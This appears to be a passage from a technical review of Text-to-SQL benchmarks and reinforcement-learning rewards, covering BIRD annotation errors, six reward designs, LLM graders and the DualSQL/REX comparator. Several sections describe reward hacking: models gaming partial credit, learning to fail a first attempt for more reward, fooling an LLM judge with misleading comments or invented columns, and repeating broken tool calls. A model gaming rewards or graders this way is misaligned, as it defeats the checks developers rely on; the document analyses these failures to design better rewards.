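Jin and colleagues compare whole rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 to −1 like Kendall's τ. The ranking on the original 100 questions has a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so sampling changed the order only moderately. Rankings on two separate samples of uncorrected questions would then have a correlation of roughly 0.72 (0.85 × 0.85). The rankings before and after correction have a correlation of only 0.32, even though they come from the same questions.

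Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 16 agents. A standard approximation gives a range of about 0.6 to 0.95 for the first and −0.2 to 0.7 for the second. The effect of the corrections could therefore be much smaller than it appears from these correlations, but it is unlikely to be just sampling noise. The rankings of individual agents are much less certain. Alpha-SQL, for instance, came third on the corrected questions with 78%, only three questions behind CHESS and GenaSQL.

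Wretblad and colleagues provide some independent support. After they corrected only the gold queries of the financial questions, GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt scored higher than DIN-SQL and MAC-SQL, two elaborate prompting methods running on the same model. Before the correction, MAC-SQL had been slightly ahead. They ran each method only once, on 106 questions.

### Corrected questions are a different test

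Rewording a question changes the task as well as the grading. A system that returned the wrong output format for the Grand Prix question can get it right once the question specifies the driver's id. The researchers also graded the agents with only the gold queries corrected, to separate the two effects.

Correcting only the gold queries raised the average score of the 16 agents from 62.4% to 70.4%, and correcting everything else as well raised it only to 70.5%. The corrected gold queries also account for much of the change in the agents' ranking. Spearman's correlation between the original ranking and the one with corrected gold queries, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.39.

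The two corrected rankings agree at only 0.59. GSR comes third if the questions are left as they were and thirteenth if they are reworded. MAC-SQL climbs four places in one version and nine in the other, while CHESS comes first in both. A ranking on the reworded questions shows which agents do best on clear requests, and these may not be the agents that best handle BIRD's original wording.

The corrections might also favour agents that run on OpenAI models. The researchers revised each item, up to three times, until they and SAR-Agent agreed, and SAR-Agent runs on an OpenAI model. So do ten of the 16 agents, which gained 11 points on average, while the other six gained three. But four of those six are fine-tuned for Text-to-SQL, and fine-tuning seems the more likely explanation for the smaller gain. Alpha-SQL, which uses a Qwen model without fine-tuning, gained 13 points.

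### Models that learn the annotators' habits

The four fine-tuned agents gained two points on average, while the other 12 gained ten. One likely reason is that fine-tuned models learn the annotators' habits, as on Spider, and lose points when someone corrects their mistakes in the gold queries.

*MCI-SQL* reports a similar result from a larger comparison. It tests Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and the paper's own system, which prompts a general-purpose model.

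| System | 1,122 unchanged questions | 412 faulty questions, original | The same 412, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-Text2SQL-R1-7B | 78.5% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
| MCI-SQL | 82.1% | 44.7% | 65.8% |

The two systems are less than four points apart on the unchanged questions but 22 points apart on the corrected ones, so the Arctic model is not simply much weaker. However, MCI-SQL's developers made the corrections themselves and may have unintentionally favoured their own system's reading of a question.

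Neither comparison isolates the effect of training, because the systems differ in many other ways. In *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*, a talk about the audit, Kang describes a small experiment that does. The team trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice with GRPO, using 164 Mini-Dev questions. One run used the original annotations, 53% of which had incorrect SQL, and the other used corrected ones. On 91 other questions, the model trained on the faulty annotations did about 5% worse. It had also learned the familiar mistake of leaving out `DISTINCT` when asked how many customers met some condition. The gap is only four or five questions, about the size of the standard error, so the experiment illustrates the problem but doesn't measure its size reliably.

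## Rewards built from the benchmark score

Almost every reinforcement learning reward for Text-to-SQL starts from the benchmark's own comparison of results. The execution reward uses only that comparison. On hard questions, the rollouts may all fail and get 0, in which case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Many developers therefore add rewards for queries that are partly right, but others think these additional rewards do more harm than good.

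### Six designs

Snowflake's Arctic models use the plainest of the six. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, set the reward to

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the result matches the gold result} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the query runs but the result differs} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The training data came from about 8,000 questions from BIRD, 8,000 from Spider and 11,800 synthetic ones. Some 3,100 BIRD and Spider questions were dropped before training because their gold query returned nothing or ran for more than five seconds. The synthetic questions came with schemas but no data, so GPT-4o wrote rows until the gold query returned something. On rows written for that purpose, an incorrect query may return the same result as the gold query by chance.

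The largest Arctic model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 71.83% on BIRD's test set and led the single-model ranking in May 2025. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) later put the best published result at 81.67%.

SQL-R1 splits the reward into stages. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SQL-R1*, give 1 point for the required answer format and −1 for any other, 2 points for a query that runs and −2 for one that doesn't, and 3 points for the right result and −3 for a wrong one. A correct query earns 6 points, a query that runs but returns the wrong result earns 0, and one that fails to run earns −1. Correct answers also get a length bonus of up to 1.5 points:

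$$S_l = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{length of reasoning and answer}}{\text{maximum length}} + \frac{\text{length of the SQL}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

The first part is meant to encourage thorough reasoning and the second to discourage extra text around the query. GRPO amplifies this small bonus on easy questions. When all rollouts are correct, their rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even slight differences into full-size advantages. The training set was 5,000 complex synthetic questions.

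Reasoning-SQL, by Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), adds up five terms. Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, write it as

$$R = w_1\cdot\text{match} + w_2\cdot\text{schema} + w_3\cdot\text{n-gram} + w_4\cdot\text{syntax} + w_5\cdot\text{judge}$$

where each $w$ is a weight and the first term is the execution reward. The schema term measures how far the query uses the same tables and columns as the gold query. The n-gram term does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, the syntax term checks that the query is valid SQL, and the last term is a grade from a language model. The training questions came from BIRD, after a language model had filtered them.

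Graph-Reward-SQL (Weng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turns the generated query and the gold query into graphs and rewards similar structure, including in the intermediate steps of a long query. Because it doesn't run the query, training needs no filled database, and a wrong query gains nothing by happening to return the right result. But the reward depends even more on the gold query, since a correct query with a different structure loses points.

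SkyRL-SQL trains an agent that writes a query, reads the result and revises the query. The reward depends only on the last query. *VerlTool* (2025), which reuses SkyRL-SQL's training questions, gives a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for anything else. Under GRPO, rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-SQL*, published in June, wanted to reward the revisions too. Their model gets up to four attempts. After each failure, a program compares the query with the gold query and names the clauses that differ, for example a missing join. The reward for the whole rollout is

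$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{exec}} + 2 \cdot 0.5^{\,k-1} + R_{\text{align}}$$

where $k$ is the attempt that first matches the gold result. The third term is 2 for a match on the first attempt, 1 on the second, and 0 if no attempt matches. The format term is worth 0.5, and so is the execution term if both the first and last queries run. The alignment term depends on $\Delta$, the last query's similarity to the gold query minus the first query's. It equals $\Delta$ if the similarity rose and −0.25 if it didn't. The training set was 20,000 questions from BIRD, Spider and a synthetic collection.

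Five of the six have results on BIRD's development set for the same starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024:

| Reward | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic, trained on BIRD alone | 50.9 | 63.9 |
| SQL-R1 | 58.2 | 63.1 |
| Reasoning-SQL | 52.3 | 64.0 |
| Graph-Reward-SQL | 52.3 | 63.0 |
| Progress-SQL | 52.3 | 64.3 |

The scores for Reasoning-SQL and Graph-Reward-SQL come from Zhang and colleagues, who quote them alongside their own measurement of the untrained model. They give only Spider scores for SkyRL-SQL, which scored 83.9% on the development set, compared with 79.7% for the untrained model.

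The rewards differ widely, yet the trained models all score between 63.0% and 64.3%. With 1,534 questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.2 points, so the scores in the table are too close to rank the models. The starting scores vary more than the final ones, mainly because of differences in prompts and voting. SQL-R1 and Progress-SQL both write eight queries per question and take the most common result. Without this vote, Progress-SQL scores 62.6%.

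Starting from a better model raises the score more than switching from one of these rewards to another. OmniSQL-7B, which was trained by imitation on 2.5 million synthetic examples, scores 63.9% in Yao and colleagues' tests before any reinforcement learning. The full Arctic recipe raises that to 68.9%.

### What partial credit pays for

Suppose someone asks which of the small shop's customers have placed an order of 20 or more. Ana's only order is for 20, Ben's is for 35 and Chloe's is for 15, so the right result is Ana and Ben. One query written by the model adds up each customer's orders and keeps customers whose total is 20 or more. It returns the right result only because each customer has a single order, and a second order of 15 would wrongly add Chloe. Another query uses `amount > 20` and returns only Ben. A third misspells a column name and fails to run.

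Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, have one of the most generous schemes for partly correct results. A query that fails to run gets −100. One that runs gets 1 point, plus up to 100 for the overlap between its result and the right one, plus 1,000 if the two are identical. If overlap means shared names divided by all names in either result, the four rewards are:

| Query | Execution reward | Arctic | SQL-R1, without length bonus | Kulkarni and Srikumar |
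|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1,101 |
| Total of 20 or more (lucky) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1,101 |
| `amount > 20` (wrong) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 51 |
| Misspelt column | 0 | 0 | −1 | −100 |

None of the four rewards separates the lucky query from the correct one, because they all start from the same result. They differ in how they score failed queries. If one rollout in a group of four uses `amount > 20` and the other three misspell the column, the execution reward is 0 for all four, so the model learns nothing from them. Under any of the other three rewards, the `amount > 20` query gets an advantage of +1.73 and the misspelled ones get −0.58 each.

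That is useful, since `amount > 20` is almost right. But a single correct query would also get +1.73 if the other three failed, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Arctic's 0.1 therefore counts for little only when another rollout in the group has succeeded, and otherwise counts as much as a full success would. `SELECT 1`, which runs on any database, also earns the same 0.1 as a query with one wrong sign.

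Rescaling also makes most of Kulkarni and Srikumar's point values irrelevant. They sampled only two queries per question, and when the two rewards differ, the higher one always becomes an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, whether the rewards are 1,101 and 51 or 51 and 50. Their training still raised SQLCoder-7B's score on questions about sports results from 31.49% to 49.83%, using 2,961 training questions that came with answers but no gold queries. A second model, CodeGemma, made fewer syntax errors after training but didn't get more questions right.

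Rewards for similar wording have a worse problem, because they can pay a lucky query more than a correct one. Return to the question of how many customers bought something, on the original tables where every customer has one order. The gold query is `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) FROM orders`. One model query omits `DISTINCT`, and the other counts the customers whose id appears among the orders, which is correct. Both return 3. Here is how they score on overlap, measured as in Reasoning-SQL by shared items divided by all items in either query, with brackets counted as words:

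| Query | Result matches | Word-pair overlap | Schema overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DISTINCT` omitted (lucky) | yes | 5/8 = 0.63 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Customers whose id is among the orders (correct) | yes | 4/18 = 0.22 | 2/4 = 0.5 |

Under a pure execution reward, the two queries score the same. With the overlap terms added, the lucky query scores higher, and if these are the only two rollouts, training pushes the model towards leaving out `DISTINCT`. The overlap terms bring back some of the penalty for unusual wording that execution rewards were meant to remove.

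Other versions have similar gaps. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to count the edits needed to turn the generated query into the gold query, and gives a reward of $1/(x+1)$ for $x$ edits. One missing word halves the reward, and a correct query that needs nine edits gets a tenth of it. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) bases its reward on the share of the gold query's tables and columns that appear in the generated query. There is no penalty for extra ones, so a query can mention every table without losing reward.

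Progress-SQL describes a shaped reward that made a model worse than it was before training. When Zhang and colleagues stopped halving the reward for success on later attempts, the training reward kept rising, but the finished model scored 47.5% on BIRD, 16.8 points below the normal version and almost five below the untrained model. On Spider, the score fell from 79.7% before training to 61.3%. The model had come to rely on the hints it got after a failed attempt, but at test time it gets one attempt and no hints.

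Without the halving, a model would get a higher reward by failing its first attempt. A model that succeeds at once would get 0.5 + 0.5 + 2, minus 0.25 because nothing improved, for a total of 2.75. One that fails first and succeeds second would get 3 plus its improvement. Learning to fail first for the higher reward would be reward hacking. With the halving, the model that succeeds second gets 2 plus its improvement and comes out ahead only if the improvement exceeds 0.75. The paper describes the maximum reward as falling with each turn, so the program may not apply the 0.25 deduction to first-attempt successes.

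### Simple or shaped

Yao and colleagues argue for simple rewards. They tried several finer-grained designs and found no significant improvement. They write that the models became "lazy" and earned easy points instead of getting the whole query right. They don't give figures for these trials, but they compare their method with three shaped rewards, retraining from the same base models.

| Starting model | Rival reward | Rival's BIRD score | Simple reward |
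|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Reasoning-SQL | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | SQL-R1 | 63.1 | 64.8 |
| OmniSQL-7B | SQL-R1 | 66.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Think2SQL | 56.1 | 63.9 |

The simple reward scores higher in every comparison, but the reward wasn't the only difference. Yao and colleagues trained on BIRD's own training questions, while SQL-R1 used synthetic ones, which put it at a disadvantage on BIRD. Yao's team also filtered their data differently from Reasoning-SQL and used a different prompt. On Spider's test set, their model scored 87.2% and Reasoning-SQL 81.4%, but the same base model scores 86.6% in their set-up without reinforcement learning, so most of that gap can't be due to the reward. In another experiment, they raised a 32-billion-parameter model's BIRD score from 67.9% to 70.5% by rewording the prompt, a larger gain than the simple reward's lead over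 Reasoning-SQL on that benchmark.

Ma and colleagues removed the terms of SQL-R1's reward one at a time. The model scored 63.1% with the full reward, 60.4% without the format term, 60.7% without the execution term, and 61.0% without the length bonus. Removing the result term, which checks the answer, lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

The experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to answer questions without a reward for right answers, and it would be odd if one could. The length bonus is given only for correct results. If Ma and colleagues kept that condition when they removed the result term, the model still got a higher reward for right answers than for wrong ones. The 0.7-point difference also amounts to only 11 questions.

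Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by training a single-attempt version of Progress-SQL with a simple reward of 2 for a match, 0.5 for a query that runs and 0.5 for the format. It scored 61.2% on BIRD, against 64.3% for the full method. Removing only the structural comparison with the gold query from the full method gave 61.6%. But Yao and colleagues' Arctic scored 64.8% with the same base model and a similarly simple reward, also using a vote. So Progress-SQL beat its own simple baseline but not the best result from a simple reward, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with Arctic.

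The structural terms may help in a way that BIRD scores don't show. On Spider, Zhang and colleagues also measured test-suite accuracy:

| Model (7 billion parameters) | Execution accuracy | Test-suite accuracy | Passing answers that fail the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.7 | 73.8 | 7% |
| Simple reward, one attempt | 84.8 | 76.9 | 9% |
| Full Progress-SQL | 87.1 | 80.9 | 7% |
| SQL-R1, retrained by Zhang and colleagues | 81.8 | 67.6 | 17% |

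SQL-R1's training raised execution accuracy by two points and lowered test-suite accuracy by six. This is consistent with the model having learned to match results by luck more often, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single retrained model, whose BIRD score of 59.8% was also below the original's. Progress-SQL did better on both execution and test-suite accuracy. Training a model to write queries structured like the gold query probably reduces how often it matches results by luck, but it also teaches the model the annotators' way of handling ties, which raises test-suite scores too.

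So far, the extra terms have not reliably improved results on BIRD over a reward that can be written in three lines. This evidence doesn't show which side is right, however. That would take several training runs with the same model, data and prompt, changing only the reward.

### Language models as graders

Unlike a comparison of results, a language model grader can use the question itself. It can detect a missing filter even when the omission doesn't change the result on the test data, and it can accept an answer with its columns in a different order.

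Reasoning-SQL uses such a judge as one term of its reward. *Sparks of Tabular Reasoning* uses one to sort queries into six classes, from "Very Bad" to "Excellent". *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) presents a judge for companies that have no gold queries. It lists the filters, calculations and groupings that the question requires and those that the SQL contains, compares the two lists, and gives one of four verdicts with a confidence between 0 and 1.

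It is less clear how far to trust these verdicts. According to Zeng and colleagues, earlier work found that GPT-4's judgements can match human preferences better than execution accuracy does, but that GPT-4 struggles with complex queries. Verdicts can also change from one run to the next, so Zeng and colleagues ask for each one several times. In the audit of BIRD, the human checkers confirmed most of what the AI reviewer had flagged, but the reviewer was checking benchmark items rather than a model's queries.

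Published results for SQLens, a set of 14 automatic checks, give an idea of how much a judge misses. Nair and colleagues summarise its results on BIRD answers from four systems. The five checks that use a language model caught 19% to 30% of the errors in meaning, at about half a second per query. The nine that use only the database caught 46% to 60% in 30 milliseconds. The paper gives 65% to 89% for all 14 together, but it adds the two ranges to get this figure, which assumes that the two groups never caught the same error.

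Grading time matters in training, where a run may need 400,000 grades. Nair and colleagues estimate that computing an execution reward that many times takes 5.5 hours. Adding the database checks raises the total to 8.9 hours, and adding the language model checks as well raises it to 64 hours.

The greater risk is that the judge's mistakes stop being random. A judge that is right 90% of the time on ordinary queries may do much worse on the queries that training produces, because every query it wrongly accepts earns a reward and becomes more likely. A model could learn to add a comment such as "counts each customer once" to a query that doesn't. Arif and Singh's judge doesn't check the schema and assumes every table and column in the query exists. That is reasonable for monitoring a finished system, but a model trained against it could invent a column called `number_of_buyers` and select it.

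Running the query as well would expose the invented column, but not the misleading comment if the query happens to return the expected result.

### Paying for speed

None of the six rewards gives credit for a fast query, even though BIRD has scored speed since 2023. Ma and colleagues come closest by capping run time during training, so that the model doesn't drift towards overly complex SQL. Progress-SQL's "latency" reward counts attempts, not run time. SQL-Trail, another multi-turn method, rewards what *BIRD-RL* (2026) calls "efficient exploration", which concerns how the agent uses its turns. These designs therefore don't show whether rewarding speed would help.

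BIRD's valid efficiency score would make a poor reward. If three correct queries run as fast as the gold query, each gets a reward of 1, while a fake query such as `SELECT 3` that returns the right number could get 100. GRPO turns these four rewards into advantages of −0.58 for each correct query and +1.73 for `SELECT 3`. Capping the credit, as BIRD's later version of the score does, wouldn't help, because rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 1.25 give the same advantages.

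Timing noise distorts run-time rewards even when the agent doesn't cheat. If four identical queries take 100, 101, 99 and 100 milliseconds, an execution reward scores them the same, but a run-time reward would strengthen one and weaken another. Developers could reward speed only when the difference is large, or score the query's form instead. Nair and colleagues propose the second approach for joins. Their reward is the smallest number of tables that could answer the question divided by the number the query joins, but they haven't trained a language model with it.

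### The reward blindness argument

Nair and colleagues try to determine which mistakes a given reward can correct. In their example, the question is how many female students are enrolled. One model joins the students to an unnecessary table of courses but still gets the right count, so it receives the full execution reward, which does nothing to discourage the join. Another model writes a query that is correct except that it filters for "Female" where the database has "F", and it receives 0, the same reward as for a nonsensical query.

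Their measure, reward error sensitivity, is the difference in average reward between queries with a certain type of error and queries without it:

$$\mathrm{RES}(R, e) = \big|\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid \sigma_e = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \sigma_e = 0] \,\big|$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is 1 if the query contains error $e$ and 0 otherwise. If queries with a wrong filter earn 0.1 on average and the rest earn 0.7, the sensitivity is 0.6.

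The reward blindness theorem concerns the case where the sensitivity is zero. Training then gives no systematic push against the error. The proof is short. If queries with and without the error have the same average reward, that average is also the average over all queries. Training subtracts it from each reward to get the advantage, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R - b \mid \sigma_e = 1] = \mathbb{E}[R - b \mid \sigma_e = 0] = 0, \qquad b = \mathbb{E}[R]$$

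and neither group gains on the other. For small steps, Nair and colleagues add that an error should become rarer in proportion to its sensitivity, provided it is independent of everything else that affects the reward.

They illustrate this with a simulation. Each query initially has a 30% chance of a filter error and a 20% chance of a join error. Filter errors change the result 90% of the time, and join errors never do. After 2,000 steps of GRPO with an execution reward, filter errors had fallen to 0.4%, while join errors were still at 20%. In a second version, 30% of join errors changed the result, and the execution reward cut join errors to 5.4% after 500 steps. Adding error detectors to the reward cut them to 2.1%, or to 3.3% when the detectors were often wrong.

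The theorem is correct, but it adds little to the definition. Zero sensitivity means that the error makes no difference to the average reward, and the theorem is that a training method driven by differences in reward won't act on such an error. The simulation has the same weakness. Nair and colleagues trained a pair of independent error probabilities rather than a language model. One of the two had no effect on the reward, so the 20% is the number they put in. In a real model the two kinds of error are connected, and a model that learns to read a schema better might make fewer of both.

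Averages can also hide a strong effect. Suppose a benchmark has two questions that need `DISTINCT`, but the annotator forgot it in the second gold query. Including `DISTINCT` earns 1 on the first question and 0 on the second, and omitting it earns the reverse. The average is 0.5 either way, so the sensitivity is zero. But GRPO compares rollouts on the same question, so it will train the model to include `DISTINCT` on the first question and omit it on the second.

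The measure would also be misleading if most of the gold queries had the mistake. It ignores the sign of the difference, so a reward that favours an error can look as sensitive as one that penalises it. The formula for small steps would then predict that the error becomes rarer, even though training makes it more common. This is a practical concern because auditors found annotation errors in about half of the BIRD questions they checked.

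The real data don't test the theory either, because the four systems behind the error counts all prompt Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none learned from a reward. Nair and colleagues checked whether errors with high sensitivity fell the most between the weakest system and the strongest. The rank correlation was 0.95 over four error types, but −0.05 when a fifth was included. They call this only a consistency check and leave training a real model to later work.

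Their list of invisible errors also combines two different problems. A query with an unnecessary join or subquery that never changes the result is clumsy but correct, so rewarding it is not a false positive. A query that reads the wrong column but happens to find the right value is a lucky query. Clumsy queries call for a reward that depends on how the query is written, like the one for joins.

Such rewards can create new loopholes. Nair and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for the share of its filter conditions that match at least one row. This would catch "Female" in place of "F", but a model could raise its share by adding conditions that are always true, such as `amount > 0`. The simulated detectors made random mistakes, which a model can't learn to exploit, but real detectors make the same mistake every time, so a model could learn to exploit them.

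Lucky queries need no new reward term, because the execution reward can penalise them once it is computed on data that expose the mistake.

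## DualSQL and a stricter comparison of results

Another way to repair the reward is to keep the single database and change how results are compared. BIRD compares results as sets, so it can't penalise repeated rows or a wrong order, and it rejects a correct table whose columns are swapped. In *DualSQL*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) at Ohio State University and Google used a stricter comparison as the training reward. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model once with each comparison. The two trained models score almost the same on BIRD's own metric, at 69.2% and 69.6%, but differ by three points on the stricter one.

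### Two agents on one model

DualSQL splits the task between two agents. The schema linker picks the tables and columns needed to answer a question, and the SQL generator writes the query from that selection. Both agents use the same model weights, so training either one also changes the other.

The agents share three tools. One runs a trial query and returns up to ten rows. Another searches table names, column names and stored values for a word. The third returns a prepared profile of a table or column, with a description written by a language model, likely links to other tables, and counts of distinct and missing values.

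The training questions came from BIRD's revised training set of about 6,600. Chen and colleagues removed 2,715 questions that an untrained Qwen3-8B answered correctly in all 16 attempts, and 466 that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 32. They then checked the 466 by hand and corrected 384 annotation errors, so most of the questions that looked too hard had probably been annotated incorrectly. With the corrected questions added back, the set had 3,755.

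### How REX compares two tables

The new comparator, robust execution match (REX), gives the model's result a similarity score against the gold result. Only a score of exactly 1 counts as a match. The paper's appendix describes the procedure:

1. If the gold query contains `ORDER BY`, REX compares the rows in the order in which they came back. Otherwise it may rearrange them.
2. Columns with the same name are compared with each other. REX pairs the remaining columns by content, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.
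3. If row order doesn't matter, REX pairs each gold row with a different row of the model's result, again for the highest total similarity. It pairs them on the columns whose names agree. If no names agree, it tries every arrangement of the columns.
4. Extra columns and extra rows lower the score.

The number of possible column arrangements rises from 24 for four columns to 3.6 million for ten. For tables with more than four columns, REX therefore lines up the rows using only the one or two columns with the most distinct values, such as an order number, and then compares the rows in that order. The paper's main text describes this step as sorting.

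If $s$ is the similarity of the paired cells, from 0 to 1, the final score is

$$s \cdot \frac{c_G}{\max(c_G, c_S)} \cdot \frac{r_G}{\max(r_G, r_S)}$$

where $c_G$ and $r_G$ are the numbers of columns and rows in the gold result, and $c_S$ and $r_S$ those in the model's.

In the small shop after Ana's second order, the gold query for which customers have placed an order returns Ana, Ben and Chloe, while a model's query that joins the two tables returns Ana twice. Every gold row has an identical row in the model's result, so $s$ is 1, but that result has four rows instead of three. The score is 0.75, and the model's query fails.

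For the Lisbon orders in the original shop data, a model returns the amount before the name. Both results have columns called `name` and `amount`, so REX pairs the columns by their headers, finds that every cell matches, and gives a score of 1. If the model had renamed its columns `buyer` and `total`, REX would have tried both column orders and found the one that matches.

| Gold result | Model's result | BIRD's comparator | REX |
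|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana, Ana, Ben, Chloe | accepts | rejects (0.75) |
| (Ana, 20), (Chloe, 15) | (20, Ana), (15, Chloe) | rejects | accepts (1) |
| Top five students, best first | The same five, weakest first | accepts | rejects |
| 3 | 4 and 3 in two columns | rejects | rejects (0.5) |
| (Ana, 20), (Chloe, 15) | (Ana, 15), (Chloe, 20) | rejects | rejects |

Spider 2.0's column-by-column rule could accept the answers in the last two rows. REX rejects the hedged count because it has an extra column, and the wrong amounts because REX compares each row as a whole.

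### Correct answers that REX rejects

The `ORDER BY` test is a rough guide to whether the question asks for ordered results. Most of BIRD's ranking questions ask only who is in the top five, but the annotator needs `ORDER BY` to find those five. A correct query that returns the same people in another order passes under BIRD's rule but fails under REX. Ties cause the same problem, because the database can return two students with equal marks in either order.

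REX can also pair the wrong rows. Suppose the gold result is (Ana, 20) and (Ana, 15), and the model returns the same rows in reverse order with the amount column renamed `total`. The only shared column name is `name`, which is Ana in both rows, so REX cannot determine which rows match. If it compares 20 with 15, the correct result fails.

Duplicates are harder to handle. BIRD's developers ignored them because their annotators disagreed about when a list should repeat a value. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, point out that a comparator that ignores duplicates treats `SELECT` and `SELECT DISTINCT` as equally likely readings of every question. That is right for only some questions, such as "What ages do people have?", for which they list queries with and without `DISTINCT` as plausible. REX instead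 assumes that the annotator's choice is always the only correct one.

The choice affects a sizeable share of BIRD's questions. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *ModularSQL*, regraded published answers to 1,532 of the development questions, counting duplicates but ignoring row order. The scores of DeepEye-SQL, a multi-stage system, fell by 5.8 to 6.8 points, depending on the model it ran on, and the score of an older GPT-4 system fell by 5.2. Some of the answers that failed only on regrading contained repeated rows that would have misled a user, and others probably just differed from an arbitrary choice by the annotator.

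Gao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *UniQL*, translated BIRD's development queries from SQLite into 15 other dialects and checked the translations by executing them. They also considered set comparison too lenient, because it could have accepted a faulty translation, so they compared duplicates as well, and row order where the query specified one. The case for strictness is stronger for translations, which should reproduce the original query's result whether or not that query answers the question well.

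### The reward, and errors on the way to a right answer

DualSQL's reward for the SQL generator is

$$R_{sql} = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.1 \cdot R_{tool} & \text{if REX finds a match} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{tool}$ is 1 if the agent used a tool. A wrong query still earns 0.1 if the whole rollout kept to the required format, and very long rollouts lose up to 0.2. The schema linker has a separate reward, based on how well its list agrees with the tables and columns in the gold query.

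The tool bonus is meant to stop the agent from answering without looking at the data. As with SQL-R1's length bonus, the standard GRPO formula can amplify it. If all 16 rollouts on a question are correct and only one uses no tool, that one gets an advantage of −3.87 and the others get +0.26 each. The bonus also rewards useless tool calls as readily as useful ones. However, there is little sign that the agents made unnecessary calls, as the trained SQL generator makes only 1.76 tool calls per question.

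More seriously, early training runs often collapsed. The agents fell into endless loops, misused the markers that separate reasoning from actions, or wrote tool calls that the program couldn't read. Chen and colleagues describe one cause as reward hacking. If a rollout continues after a format error, the agents can learn that such errors are acceptable as long as the final answer is correct.

If an agent writes a broken tool call, tries again and submits the right query, it earns the full reward. GRPO then gives every token in the rollout the same positive advantage, including those of the broken call. The model becomes more likely to write broken calls, until it can no longer finish the task. No comparator could prevent this by examining the result, because the final query is correct and the reward isn't a false positive.

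Chen and colleagues therefore had a program check every turn. Each turn must contain some reasoning, followed by either a valid tool call or a final answer. An agent may not repeat a call with identical arguments, and text after the final answer may take up at most half of the turn. The program ends the rollout at the first violation, so the agent cannot earn the reward for a correct query.

Ending the rollout with a zero reward would also penalise the sensible steps before the error, so the training method adjusts the model only on the turn with the mistake. During testing, the agent instead gets an error message and may try again.

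Accuracy on BIRD kept rising with these safeguards, while a run without them collapsed. Chen and colleagues removed all the safeguards at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much ending the rollout contributed.

### Training with each comparator

To test REX as a reward, Chen and colleagues trained the SQL generator twice, using Qwen3-8B without a schema linker and changing only the comparator in the reward. They then graded both models on BIRD's development set with both scores.

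| Comparator in the reward | EX (%) | REX (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EX | 69.2 | 63.7 | 5.5 |
| REX | 69.6 | 66.7 | 2.9 |

The model trained on EX was worse at questions that require `DISTINCT` or `ORDER BY`, which are the cases EX can't distinguish. A rollout whose result wrongly repeats rows gets the same reward under EX as one without the repeats, while REX rewards only the one without them.

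The damage hardly shows in EX, BIRD's own score. The gap is 3.0 points in REX (about 46 questions) but only 0.4 points in EX (about six), so a developer who trained and tested on EX would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a cleaner reward gives better results even on a benchmark with a coarser score. Six questions are weak evidence for that, especially as the paper gives only one result for each reward. The improvement in REX is better supported, though one would expect training on a score to raise it. How much of the improvement a user would notice depends on how often BIRD's gold queries use `DISTINCT` and `ORDER BY` for a good reason.

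A stricter reward may also work better when the agent can see its own results. Chen and colleagues trained another version with the same reward but made it answer in a single turn, without tools. It scored 67.3% on EX but 61.3% on REX. When they removed the query tool from the finished DualSQL-8B, its EX fell from 71.1% to 68.6%, while its REX fell from 68.6% to 61.8%. Repeated rows are easier to notice in the output of a trial query than to predict from a schema, which would explain why REX fell more.

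### Results on BIRD and Spider

The full system, with both agents trained together, scores 1.5 points higher on EX and 1.9 points higher on REX than the SQL generator alone. The table gives averages over eight test runs. The models were trained only on BIRD questions, so Spider tests whether they can handle unfamiliar data.

| Model | BIRD EX | BIRD REX | Spider EX | Spider REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
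| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 59.6 | 52.8 | 78.9 | 81.4 |
| DualSQL-4B | 68.0 | 64.0 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.9 | 56.6 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| SQL generator alone, 8B | 69.6 | 66.7 | 82.7 | 80.6 |
| DualSQL-8B | 71.1 | 68.6 | 83.1 | 80.8 |

DualSQL-8B leads the largest Arctic model by only 0.6 points, or about nine questions. The Arctic model scored 70.5% on the same BIRD questions and has four times as many parameters.

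On Spider, both 4-billion-parameter models score higher on REX than on EX. This can happen because REX is stricter about duplicates and row order but more lenient about column order, and the paper's appendix also mentions flexible handling of data types. The score rises if REX accepts more answers with swapped columns than it rejects for other reasons. Spider's official score also ignored column order, which is why Zhong and colleagues let their adapted test suites ignore it.

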